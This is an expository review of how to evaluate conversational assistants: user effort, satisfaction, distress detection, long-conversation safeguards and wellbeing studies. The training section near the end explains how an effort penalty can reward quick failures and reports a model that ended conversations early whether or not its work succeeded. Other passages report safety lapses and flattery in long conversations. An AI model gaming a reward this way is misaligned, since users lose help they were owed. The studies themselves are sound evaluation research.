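Changes in a user's own style may help detect frustration or distress. One method that looks for unusual messages scored 20.0% when given only the latest message and 32.8% when also given the user's previous one. In one example, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". A terse message is weak evidence by itself because some people always write that way, so an evaluator could compare each message with the same user's earlier ones.

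### How satisfaction changes across turns

In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored satisfaction after each exchange (a user message and its reply) in 378 real coding conversations with older models. Satisfaction was lower in longer conversations and rarely rose from low to high. Bug fixing made up 11.5% to 15.1% of the tasks in conversations of two to four exchanges, about a quarter in those of five or six, and 71.4% in those of 14.

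Satisfaction also varied with the pattern of the conversation. Conversations that branched into several lines of work averaged 5.7 exchanges and ended with the lowest satisfaction. When users kept returning to the same starting point to ask for something different, 30.5% of conversations ended with two low scores in a row.

These findings are associations. A hard bug can cause both the early failure and the later dissatisfaction, and users with easy problems leave early, so hard problems are more common in long conversations. The method may also miss recoveries. The researchers inferred satisfaction from the text, mostly with a language model, but a user whose program finally works may close the window without writing anything. LLM judges can also overrate satisfaction, as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o did relative to human annotators on a sample of 112 conversations.

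To test whether early errors cause lasting dissatisfaction, an evaluator could give all users the same task and the same number of scripted errors, but randomly assign whether the errors come early or late. A short rating after each reply would show whether satisfaction recovers. It would also provide data on some of the users who leave without complaining.

### Distress and the assistant's replies

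Most tests of distress score the assistant's replies, partly because researchers can do this without exposing vulnerable people to bad replies. These tests measure the quality of support, so a good score doesn't prove that anyone felt better.

Even experts disagree about what they see in a transcript. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 mental health experts, some still in training, with three language models. A rupture is a strain in the relationship between a therapist and a client, such as when the client stops engaging and gives one-word answers. The study adapted 21 short scenarios from a manual for rating therapy sessions, with a chatbot as the therapist.

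| Who labelled the ruptures | Matched the manual's broad category | Matched its specific type |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers wrote each scenario to display a particular label, and the models mostly matched explicit phrases to labels, so their high scores don't mean that they understand ruptures better than clinicians. Experts also considered information the scenarios left out, such as tone of voice and whether the client always gives short answers. Experts who knew the manual well matched more of its categories. In one scenario, all seven experts chose the same label, which differed from the manual's. This is as much a reason to doubt the manual's label as to doubt the experts.

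The experts rated the models' proposed responses as only moderately effective, finding them scripted and too quick to start problem-solving. But nobody rated the experts' own proposals the same way, and no real client reacted to either set. The study therefore supports having clinicians judge replies, but it doesn't show that clinicians would have resolved the ruptures better.

Recognising distress and acting on it need separate scores. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 35.3% of cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards help. In these cases, the model usually still offered some route to human help.

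Averages over a conversation can also hide the worst moment. In a scenario from *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) in which a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score averaged 6.76 over the conversation but fell to 3.6 during the early disclosure. An evaluator should report the lowest score next to the average, but only after checking that raters agree on single turns, because the clinicians who worked on *DistressBench* barely did.

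### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", but gave no failure rate. For example, ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

OpenAI has since reported improvements from its own tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting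 rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

#### The same signs of distress, together or spread out

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote an everyday conversation with 21 user turns, about things like cooking and replying to a friend. For each of nine scenarios, they added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as sleeping badly and avoiding people. The user mentioned either all five in the last message or one in every fifth message, ending with the last.

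Mental health support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each scenario. An LLM judge then classified the final replies. The table shows the percentage that met the support workers' standard and the percentage that at least gently suggested getting support.

| Model | Met standard: together | Met standard: spread out | Suggested support: together | Suggested support: spread out |
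|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 96 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 94 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |

The user's script was otherwise the same, so the experiment shows that spreading out the signs caused weaker replies. Both versions were equally long, so it didn't test the effect of length. The models may have given more weight to the latest message, which contained either all five signs or only one. A researcher could test length by keeping the signs together and varying how much ordinary conversation comes before them.

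GPT-5.5's fall from 59% to 3% looks less extreme alongside the other columns. The model still suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually expected a firmer response, and their expectations hardly dropped when the signs were spread out.

The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the system prompts, safety classifiers and memory that a finished product may have. Newer models have also come out since. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test on the product that people use. The scripted user never answers when the assistant asks how they are, although a real person might.

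#### Other harms that appear after the first reply

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models break rules meant to protect users from unhealthy attachment, such as those against flattery and against presenting the assistant as a substitute for human relationships. The multi-turn test used 229 real conversations with two to five user turns and 728 checks for specific violations.

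| Model | Checks violated, opening message | Checks violated, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |

Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate in both tests. It broke at least one rule in 39% of the multi-turn conversations and 32% of the opening messages.

A model's violation rate can be higher over several replies even if no single reply got worse, because a multi-turn check counts as violated if any reply breaks the rule. If a model had a 13.8% chance of breaking the rule in each of two independent replies, it would violate about 26% of the checks, more than Grok 4.7 did. The two tests also used different conversations, and a violation doesn't prove that a user was harmed. The multi-turn test is still useful because it can change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but 14th of the 16 models over several turns.

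*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng and Kang, 2026) stress-tested three models in long mental health conversations. The models most often overstepped by promising that something was certain or free of risk. A filter for forbidden words would probably miss these promises because they sound kind.

Regular reminders to stay grounded may reduce how far an assistant endorses unsupported beliefs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in a small study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They ran 12-turn conversations with nine invented users under three conditions: regular reminders, a single safety instruction, and no intervention. LLM judges scored the assistant's endorsement of unsupported beliefs from −1 to 4. Regular reminders lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared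 with no intervention, but showed no detectable improvement over the single instruction. The result is causal evidence about simulated conversations, but with nine invented users and no human judges, it can't show that real people would benefit.

### Wellbeing over weeks

A rating at the end of a chat can't show whether regular use leaves someone lonelier or more dependent. Researchers have to measure loneliness and dependence before people start using the assistant and again weeks later.

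*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

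People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, with less social contact, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is only an association, because participants chose how long to chat, and someone whose loneliness was already getting worse may have chatted more.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or something else may explain the change. Voice users reported less loneliness and dependence than text users, but only in an analysis that adjusted for time spent. That adjustment can distort the comparison because the treatment itself changed how much time people spent. They spent 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text.

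*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the preregistered questions. They cover voice and topic, which the researchers assigned at random, but not heavy use.

Later experiments have tested other effects:

- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which chance assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, although a trial of this size could miss a small one.
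- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Compared with a neutral AI, a flattering one narrowed the gap between people's wish for advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This is causal evidence of a small change in preference. The explanation that people felt understood by the AI is less certain, because the researchers didn't assign that feeling.
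- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested an AI that tried to build a relationship with its users. It improved their mood for a while, but a month of use brought no benefit on measures of loneliness, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing.

The last two results show why satisfaction is a poor measure of wellbeing. People can enjoy a conversation that has no later benefit for them, or that slightly changes whom they turn to for advice.

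Surveys without random assignment can't establish whether chatbots cause loneliness or dependence. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to be less lonely later, but they also tended to become more anxious about social contact, which predicted more loneliness. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups but haven't established how much of it chatbots cause across the population.

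A follow-up study should use the same questionnaire at the start, at the end and some weeks later. It should include people who stopped using the assistant, since it may have served them worst. To learn whether the assistant caused any change, the study also needs a randomly assigned comparison group.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of conversations involve serious distress, and a detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 distressed ones and 4,950 of the other 99,000, so only about 15% of its 5,850 flags would be correct.

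Serious distress may be much rarer. Peart and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The table shows what happens when the same detector is applied once to each of 100,000 cases.

| Share in distress | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
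|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.15% | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |
| 0.07% | 63 | 4,997 | 1.2% |

At a prevalence of 0.15%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half its alarms to be correct. Testing for that specificity takes thousands of harmless conversations, because even a detector that raised no false alarms in 3,000 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.1%.

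Checking every turn makes the problem worse. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless 20-turn conversation is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Checking only the ten user turns lowers the share of conversations wrongly flagged to 40%. But errors often cluster in the same conversation, because the same turn of phrase can trigger the detector repeatedly. If the detector flags every turn in a conversation because of one person's dark humour, and flags none in other conversations, the share could be as low as 5%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the rate on whole conversations.

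Requiring two alarms before acting would reduce the 64% to 26%, but it would miss a person who mentions suicide only once. It may be better to act at once on explicit statements and combine weaker signs over several turns.

A detector can also correctly flag a conversation but at the wrong turn. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports lower sensitivity for individual turns than for whole conversations, mostly because of disagreement about when the risk appeared. Evaluators should report both the share of distressed conversations a detector finds and how many turns late it flags them.

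False alarms also distort estimates of how common distress is. The correction in the section on abandonment subtracts the false-alarm rate, so it works only if that rate is very accurate. If the detector above has a false-alarm rate of 5.5% and the evaluator assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is 1.6% instead of 1%. The estimates for two assistants could differ by that much just because one attracts more users who joke about death.

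### Consent, stopping rules and privacy

People who agree to share their chats haven't necessarily agreed to have someone assess their mental health. *EUDAIMONIA* used conversations from people who let researchers collect their chats anonymously in return for free access to ChatGPT. Because many of the messages disclose loneliness or distress, the paper used them only as test material and reported combined results. A study that labels individuals as distressed, or contacts them later, should ask for consent to do so. The consent form should explain who will read the conversations, what will happen if one is flagged, and how to withdraw.

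The safest approach is to test the assistant with scripted users first, as Peart and colleagues did, and involve real people only once it handles those conversations acceptably. Researchers shouldn't upset vulnerable people on purpose to test an assistant. Scripted errors in a low-stakes task, such as finding a train, are enough to study annoyance and fatigue.

A study with real users needs stopping rules before the first session. Some rules apply to each participant. The session ends if the participant asks to stop, and the measurement ends if they say they might harm themselves, at which point a trained person takes over. Other rules apply to the whole study, which might pause if one assistant gives a dangerous reply or if distress scores in one group pass a preset limit. Someone independent of the developer should have the power to stop the study.

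An automatic alarm shouldn't end a conversation by itself. At 1% prevalence, the detector in the example would cut off 5.5 harmless conversations for each distressed one it caught, and a person in distress might take the cut-off as a rejection. An alarm is better used to bring in a trained reviewer or prompt a gentle question. The study therefore has to enroll no more participants than its reviewers can handle, including during evenings and weekends if sessions run then.

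Privacy and safety can conflict. In 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but that it might refer cases where reviewers found an imminent threat to others. Its 2026 system keeps short notes about serious risks for a limited time. These notes let ChatGPT consider warning signs from an earlier chat, which can protect users, but they also record users' worst moments.

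An evaluator can reduce the privacy risk by storing names separately from transcripts, restricting who can read flagged conversations, and deleting the text once the labels are final. The labels need the same protection, since "possible psychosis" next to a user number can harm the user even without the chat text. Removing names may not be enough, because a message that mentions a dying parent, a home town and a Friday train can identify its writer.

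## Separating useful effort from wasted effort

Two conversations can take the same effort from users even when much of it was wasted in only one of them. In the train conversation, the user spends three of four messages restating facts from the opening request. Another user might also send four messages while planning a trip to Paris, first asking for trains before noon, then whether there is a night train, then what a berth costs, and finally choosing one. Both conversations have eight turns, but the second user could not have put everything in the first message, because each later message depended on the previous reply.

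Effort is useful if the result would have been worse without it, and wasted if the user could have skipped it and been just as well off. Logs don't directly record which effort was useful, because that depends on how the conversation would have gone without it. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by comparing effort with the quality of the result, or by looking at what each difficulty led to.

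### PARADISE

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues started from an earlier comparison of two spoken timetable services for Italian trains. Agent A asked callers to confirm each detail, while agent B folded the confirmation into its next question. Agent A completed more tasks, but its dialogues were about twice as long, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more. PARADISE answers this with a single score:

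performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Task success, κ, is the kappa statistic from the section on repair, applied to the facts that caller and system had to exchange, such as the departure city. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as elapsed time or the number of repairs. N turns each figure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that seconds and repairs can go into the same sum. The evaluator finds the weights α and wᵢ by asking users how satisfied they were and running a regression that predicts their answers from task success and the costs.

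Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It drops dialogue length, which rises and falls with the number of repairs and so adds little. Agent A's higher task success adds about 0.10 to its score, but its extra repairs subtract about 0.54, for a total of −0.44. Agent B scores +0.44 despite completing fewer tasks.

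With real systems, the weights depend heavily on the data. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, the number of user turns and the accuracy of speech recognition explained 42% of the variation in satisfaction. Task success had no significant effect because users completed 33 of the 36 tasks, and a regression can't reliably estimate the effect of something that hardly varies. Failure would presumably still have made those users less satisfied. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, task success did matter, and together with recognition accuracy and elapsed time it explained 55% of the variation.

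*Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation* (2016) objects that evaluators must recompute the weights for each system. Walker and colleagues themselves advised caution about applying weights to other systems or tasks. They also pointed out that their success measure treats all correct solutions as equal. If a caller spends four more turns finding an express train instead of a local one, PARADISE counts the extra turns against the system and gives no credit for the faster train, even though the effort may have been worthwhile.

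The method also needs a list of the correct facts, which exists for a timetable enquiry but not for a wedding speech. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as a common baseline but a poor fit for more sophisticated chatbots. Satisfaction is also a questionable measure, since the students Ojewale and colleagues studied gave high ratings on average even though many of their conversations failed.

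### Quality minus cost

In September 2026, Imai and colleagues adapted PARADISE to work with AI assistants. They replaced the list of facts with a score for the finished product, and gave quality and cost equal weight instead of fitting the weights to satisfaction:

index = z(quality) − z(cost)

Effort is measured as the weighted token count from the section on logs. Both z-scores compare a session only with others on the same task, because a literature review normally takes more text than a chart.

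Three of the four tasks come from Collaborative Gym, a platform where people work with an agent that can search, run code and edit a shared document. The agents ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 184 of the 228 sessions ended with a finished product. For the fourth task, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a collection of chat logs and submit a chart. An LLM judge scored each product from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated with those of two of the researchers at 0.68 for Collaborative Gym and 0.74 for the charts. The two researchers agreed with each other at 0.81.

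| Task | Sessions collected | Correlation of quality with cost | Correlation of the index with how often the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a related-work section | 47 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Travel planning | 112 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Analysing a table of data | 69 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| Making a chart | 42 | −0.48 | −0.05 |

Among travel plans in the top quality band, the measured burden ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a 70-fold difference. These are the two most extreme sessions, and the upper figure probably overstates the user's effort. If nearly all of it came from the agent's text, the agent wrote about 120,000 tokens, or 90,000 words, which would take more than six hours to read, so the user almost certainly skimmed. Still, in the other tasks too, the measured burden often differed by a factor of ten or more between sessions with equal scores, so a quality score alone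 is a poor guide to burden.

More interaction was associated with better work in the related-work and travel tasks, and with worse work in the chart task. Imai and colleagues suggest that a literature review gains from elaboration, whereas a long session on a chart often means debugging or indecision. The scoring may also contribute, because the travel rubric gives top marks only to plans that name a flight, a hotel and a restaurant for every meal, and a longer session gives more chances to add missing items. Either way, a fixed penalty on length would score some tasks unfairly.

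#### What the index can hide

A poor plan that took little effort can get the same index as an excellent plan that took a lot. If one session is a standard deviation below average on both quality and effort, and another is a standard deviation above average on both, each gets an index of zero. Evaluators should therefore report quality and effort separately.

Very long sessions also distort the scale. Suppose nine travel plans take between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, evenly spaced, and a tenth takes 60,000. The tenth inflates the standard deviation so much that the fivefold difference across the other nine moves the index by only about 0.2. Taking the logarithm of the token count first would reduce this problem.

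#### Users' ratings barely reflect the cost

If users mind wasted effort, they should give lower ratings to sessions that took more effort but produced equal quality. Imai and colleagues tested this on six rating questions and found a clear effect on only one, overall satisfaction in Collaborative Gym (a correlation of −0.24 with quality held constant). On the chart task, students were more confident in their result when it had taken more effort (+0.41). People may trust what they have worked for, or careful students may have worked longer and had good reason to be confident.

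The ratings also barely correlated with the judge's quality scores (−0.09 to +0.14). Perhaps users couldn't tell good work from bad, or the rubric missed what they wanted. A traveller who likes to choose restaurants on the spot might be delighted with a plan that scores 3. This is also a problem for PARADISE, because an evaluator who fitted its weights to the students' confidence would probably count extra effort as a benefit.

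#### Early questions from the agent

The researchers also compared the quarter of sessions with the highest index to the quarter with the lowest. In the top quarter, 44% of the agent's turns contained a question probing or clarifying what the user wanted, against 27% in the bottom quarter, though an appendix gives 51% and 25%. In the first 30% of the session, the figures were 48% and 31%. Imai and colleagues conclude that productive agents clarify early, which spares users from correcting them later.

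Part of this gap comes from session length. Agents asked the same number of questions in both groups, 1.81 per session on average, but the top sessions were about half as long. The index itself favors short sessions, and the same number of questions in fewer turns gives a higher rate.

The users' own behaviour is better evidence. They made about 0.08 repairs per turn in the bottom quarter and 0.04 in the top, a difference that length alone doesn't explain. But vague or difficult tasks could cause both more repairs and a lower index. To find out whether early questions help, researchers would have to randomly assign which agents ask them.

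### What friction leads to

The November 2026 study by Shao and colleagues looked at what happened after each difficulty, whereas Imai and colleagues judged finished products. It used a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations and excluded Anthropic's coding agents. Anthropic ran the researchers' questions through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label conversations and then groups similar ones. The researchers received descriptions and counts for the groups but did not see any conversations.

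Friction occurred in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user made a vague request and the model guessed wrong. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, mostly because the task was beyond its abilities (28.5%) or because it made something up (8.3%). The user alone caused it in 19.4%, nearly always by making a vague request.

The labelling model then classified the friction by its outcome. Friction was productive if it led to clarification, learning or a better result, and unproductive if it caused only confusion or delay. A "mixed" label covered progress that came with significant drawbacks or left problems unresolved.

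Users took active steps to recover in most conversations with friction (78.7%), but some steps worked better than others.

| What the user did | Friction that turned out productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Any attempt to clarify | 67.1% |
| Any direct repair | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request was less effective. It was unproductive in 19.8% of cases overall, and in 40.4% of cases where the user was working around an image that was unavailable to the model.

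These rates don't show that challenging the model causes better results. Someone who can challenge its reasoning probably knows the subject, which may itself lead to better results. Rewording may also do worse because some users try it on problems it can't fix, such as a missing image. The researchers couldn't check these explanations because they had only grouped data.

Productive friction was somewhat more common in demanding work. A third of the topics, including debugging software and developing a brand identity, had high rates of both friction and productive friction. These topics accounted for 40.8% of the consequential and high-stakes tasks.

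The labels are uncertain. In the ten-conversation check, the model's labels matched the researchers' only 56% of the time until the researchers rewrote its instructions. The researchers also couldn't see when someone gave up and moved to a new chat or another tool, so the productive shares are probably too high.

### Why longer conversations still fail more often

Friction may often be productive, but longer conversations were less likely to succeed in two studies. In Ojewale and colleagues' pilot, failed conversations had about twice as many user turns as successful ones. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found the same tendency in 20,969 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. Each additional turn was associated with 21% lower odds of success, even after they adjusted for task complexity and user skill.

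Much of the conflict arises because the studies count different things. Potts and Sudhof treat a conversation as successful only if it contains no sign of failure, so an error that the user fixes still makes the whole conversation a failure. Longer conversations therefore have more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, 34% of conversations with four replies would count as failures, and 57% of those with eight. The methods would therefore describe the train conversation quite differently.

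| Method | Probable verdict on the train conversation |
|---|---|
| PARADISE | Full task success, minus the cost of three repairs |
| Imai and colleagues' index | A good result at about three times the necessary cost |
| Shao and colleagues' labels | Friction with a productive or mixed outcome |
| Potts and Sudhof's labels | A failure, because several replies missed what the user had asked for |

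Whether follow-up effort looks useful also depends on the comparison group. Most of the students' conversations with a follow-up message succeeded, but they succeeded less often than those without one. Working through friction can be worthwhile and still be worse than getting the right answer at once.

Hard tasks also tend to produce long conversations, and adjusting for complexity accounts only for the difficulty a language model can recognise from the transcript.

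Better data could show how much of the disagreement remains. To collect it, researchers would give people the same tasks, judge only the final result, and follow up with anyone who left. They could then compare conversations that had run into similar trouble to see whether further turns improved the result. The strongest test would vary the turns randomly, for instance by having the assistant ask a clarifying question in a random half of the conversations and guess in the other half.

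### When a clarifying question repays its cost

A question costs the user some reading and writing now but may save a repair later. It is worth asking if:

p × s × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the assistant would guess wrong without asking, *s* is the chance that the question prevents the mistake, *L* is the burden the mistake would place on the user, and *c* is the burden of the question.

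In the train conversation, each wrong train added 140 weighted tokens to the user's burden, and the question about the budget added 25. Suppose the user had never mentioned a budget. If the question is certain to prevent a wrong guess, asking it reduces the expected burden when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 25/140, or 18%. If the question works only half the time, the threshold rises to 36%. A non-refundable booking would make *L* far larger, so even a small chance of error would justify asking.

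Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark around this trade-off in July 2026. Each test begins with an ambiguous request, such as a question about a contestant when there were two, a man and a woman. The simulated user has one meaning in mind. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words before it answers, and the software scores the whole conversation:

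reward = success − cost of the assistant's tokens − penalties

Success is 1 if the assistant settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. Penalties apply to behavior such as asking irrelevant questions or asking questions after the meaning is clear. Regret is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and chooses its questions strategically. The researchers divide regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately. A result of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than if it had answered immediately.

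| Model | Right meaning | Questioning turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning as often as GPT-4.1, but its longer conversations offset nearly all the benefit of asking. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much as the planner. In a separate test on product recommendations, none of the three models clearly did better than recommending something immediately, with normalised regret of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01.

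The benchmark measures wasted questions better than it measures user burden. It penalizes the assistant's tokens but not the length of the user's answers, so a question that takes ten words to ask and a paragraph to answer receives only a small penalty. K2Think's very low reward comes mainly from using about 11 times as many tokens per questioning turn as Llama 4 Scout. If some of those tokens were hidden reasoning, the user didn't have to read them.

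Ta and colleagues also chose requests in which no meaning clearly dominates, and made all the meanings equally likely. In practice, one meaning is often far more common than the rest, so a guess is more likely to be right. A developer can estimate *p* for a real assistant by sampling ambiguous requests and checking how often its first guess was right.

### How results vary with user skill

The value of a question also depends on who answers it. Ta and colleagues repeated their test with simulated users who replied vaguely or contradicted themselves. Llama 4 Maverick found the right meaning about as often with contradictory users (76.9%) as with cooperative ones (77.5%), but took 2.5 questioning turns instead of 1.6. The success rate alone would not show most of that extra work. Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 turns to 2.3, and its success rate still fell from 71.1% to 67.1%.

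Skilled users can appear to have more trouble than beginners when they attempt harder tasks. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the skill users showed in each conversation on a four-level scale, based on behaviour such as refining a request or questioning an answer. At the highest level, 64% of conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% at the lowest. Tasks at the highest level also averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 at the lowest.

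Failures were also easier to see in the most skilled users' conversations. Only 22% of those failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem, compared with 86% among the least skilled users. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives invisible failures in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users'. An evaluator who counted only complaints and corrections would conclude that the assistant served beginners best, although beginners were more likely to leave with a bad answer they hadn't questioned.

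With complexity and length held constant, each step up in skill raised the odds of success by about 12%. This effect is modest, and it is hard to interpret because the model rated only the skill shown in the conversation. An expert who asks for a quick fact therefore looks like a beginner. Refining a request also takes extra turns, so long conversations give users more opportunities to show skill. Measuring skill before the conversation, with a short test or a question about experience, would avoid both problems.

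Checking and correcting an assistant's answers is often useful effort for someone who knows how to use the assistant. A prompt to "review this answer carefully" might help a beginner catch an error but just give an expert more to read, so it makes sense to report effort and results separately for experienced and inexperienced users.

### Effort as a training penalty

Developers can use measures of effort to train an assistant as well as to evaluate it. Training usually rewards single replies, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the repairs it prevents. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply by how those continuations turn out. Imai and colleagues describe the reward as combining task success and the quality of the interaction with a penalty for making the user read and write too much.

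An assistant can reduce user effort by helping less, and a penalty on effort can reward this. Suppose one way of responding solves 80% of tasks with an effort score of 0.6, and another solves 60% with an effort score of 0.1. If the reward is the success rate minus *w* times the effort score, the second way earns more reward when *w* exceeds 0.4.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, used a much smaller penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to draft a reply, predict how the user would respond to it, and revise the draft if the prediction was a complaint. The user, played by a larger model, saw only the final draft. The training reward was:

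reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

Half of the effort score came from the number of user turns, 40% from the length of the assistant's visible messages and 10% from the length of the user's. The table compares this version with one trained without the penalty. Scores are out of 100. The last two columns count the user's replies after the opening request, leaving out conversations that had none.

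| Task | Score, penalty | Score, no penalty | Tokens shown, penalty | Tokens shown, no penalty | User replies, penalty | User replies, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 79.6 | 82.2 | 541 | 871 | 2.24 | 2.23 |
| Coding | 51.1 | 54.4 | 460 | 527 | 2.57 | 2.98 |
| Writing | 19.1 | 19.2 | 960 | 1,396 | 3.89 | 5.00 |

With the penalty, users had less to read in all three tasks and wrote fewer replies in two. Scores were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. With the penalty in place, training the model to predict the user's response cut user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, while scores rose.

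#### How a tiny penalty can reward a short failure

With a weight of 0.01, effort can lower the reward by at most one point out of 100, but it can still affect training. The model attempts each task several times, and the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When every attempt gets the same task score, the rewards differ only because of effort, and the division magnifies that difference.

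Suppose four attempts at a maths problem all fail, with effort scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards differ by less than a hundredth of a point, but after the division the shortest failure gets about +1.16. In a group where two attempts succeed and two fail, each success gets about +0.87. The method can therefore encourage a quick failure more strongly than a correct answer, at least on problems the model can't yet solve.

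Zeng and colleagues' simpler comparison model gave short but poor help. They trained it on the same reward as the full method, but without the drafting and predicting steps. It ended writing conversations after one draft and coding conversations after the first program, whether or not the program worked. When the first program failed, its average score stayed at 30.0, while the full method reached 46.2 by using the user's feedback. The researchers call this "collapsed interaction" and leave the model out of their comparison of user effort. The untrained model also stopped after the first draft or program, so the penalty did not cause the early stopping, but training with the penalty did not correct it either.

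Rewarding questions doesn't reliably solve the problem. A bonus that kept the model from settling on one kind of action led it to ask more questions, but its task score fell in all three areas. All of these results come from simulated users.

A safer design would compare effort only among attempts that solve the task equally well, so that a failed attempt gets no credit for being short. Developers would still need to check the result with real users, because they may disagree with a simulated user about whether a task is solved.

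## Setting up and reporting a comparison of two assistants

Suppose a developer has two versions of a train-booking assistant, A and B. B asks more questions before it proposes a train, and the developer wants to know whether this makes booking less work for users. An evaluator has to decide who will use the assistants, on which tasks, and how to count the people who quit before finishing.

### The question

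A testable question about which assistant is less work needs one main measure, because one assistant may need less typing and the other less reading. It also needs a difference big enough to matter and an outcome that must not get worse. For example, does assistant B lower users' workload by at least five points out of 100 compared with assistant A, without lowering the share of users who get the right ticket?

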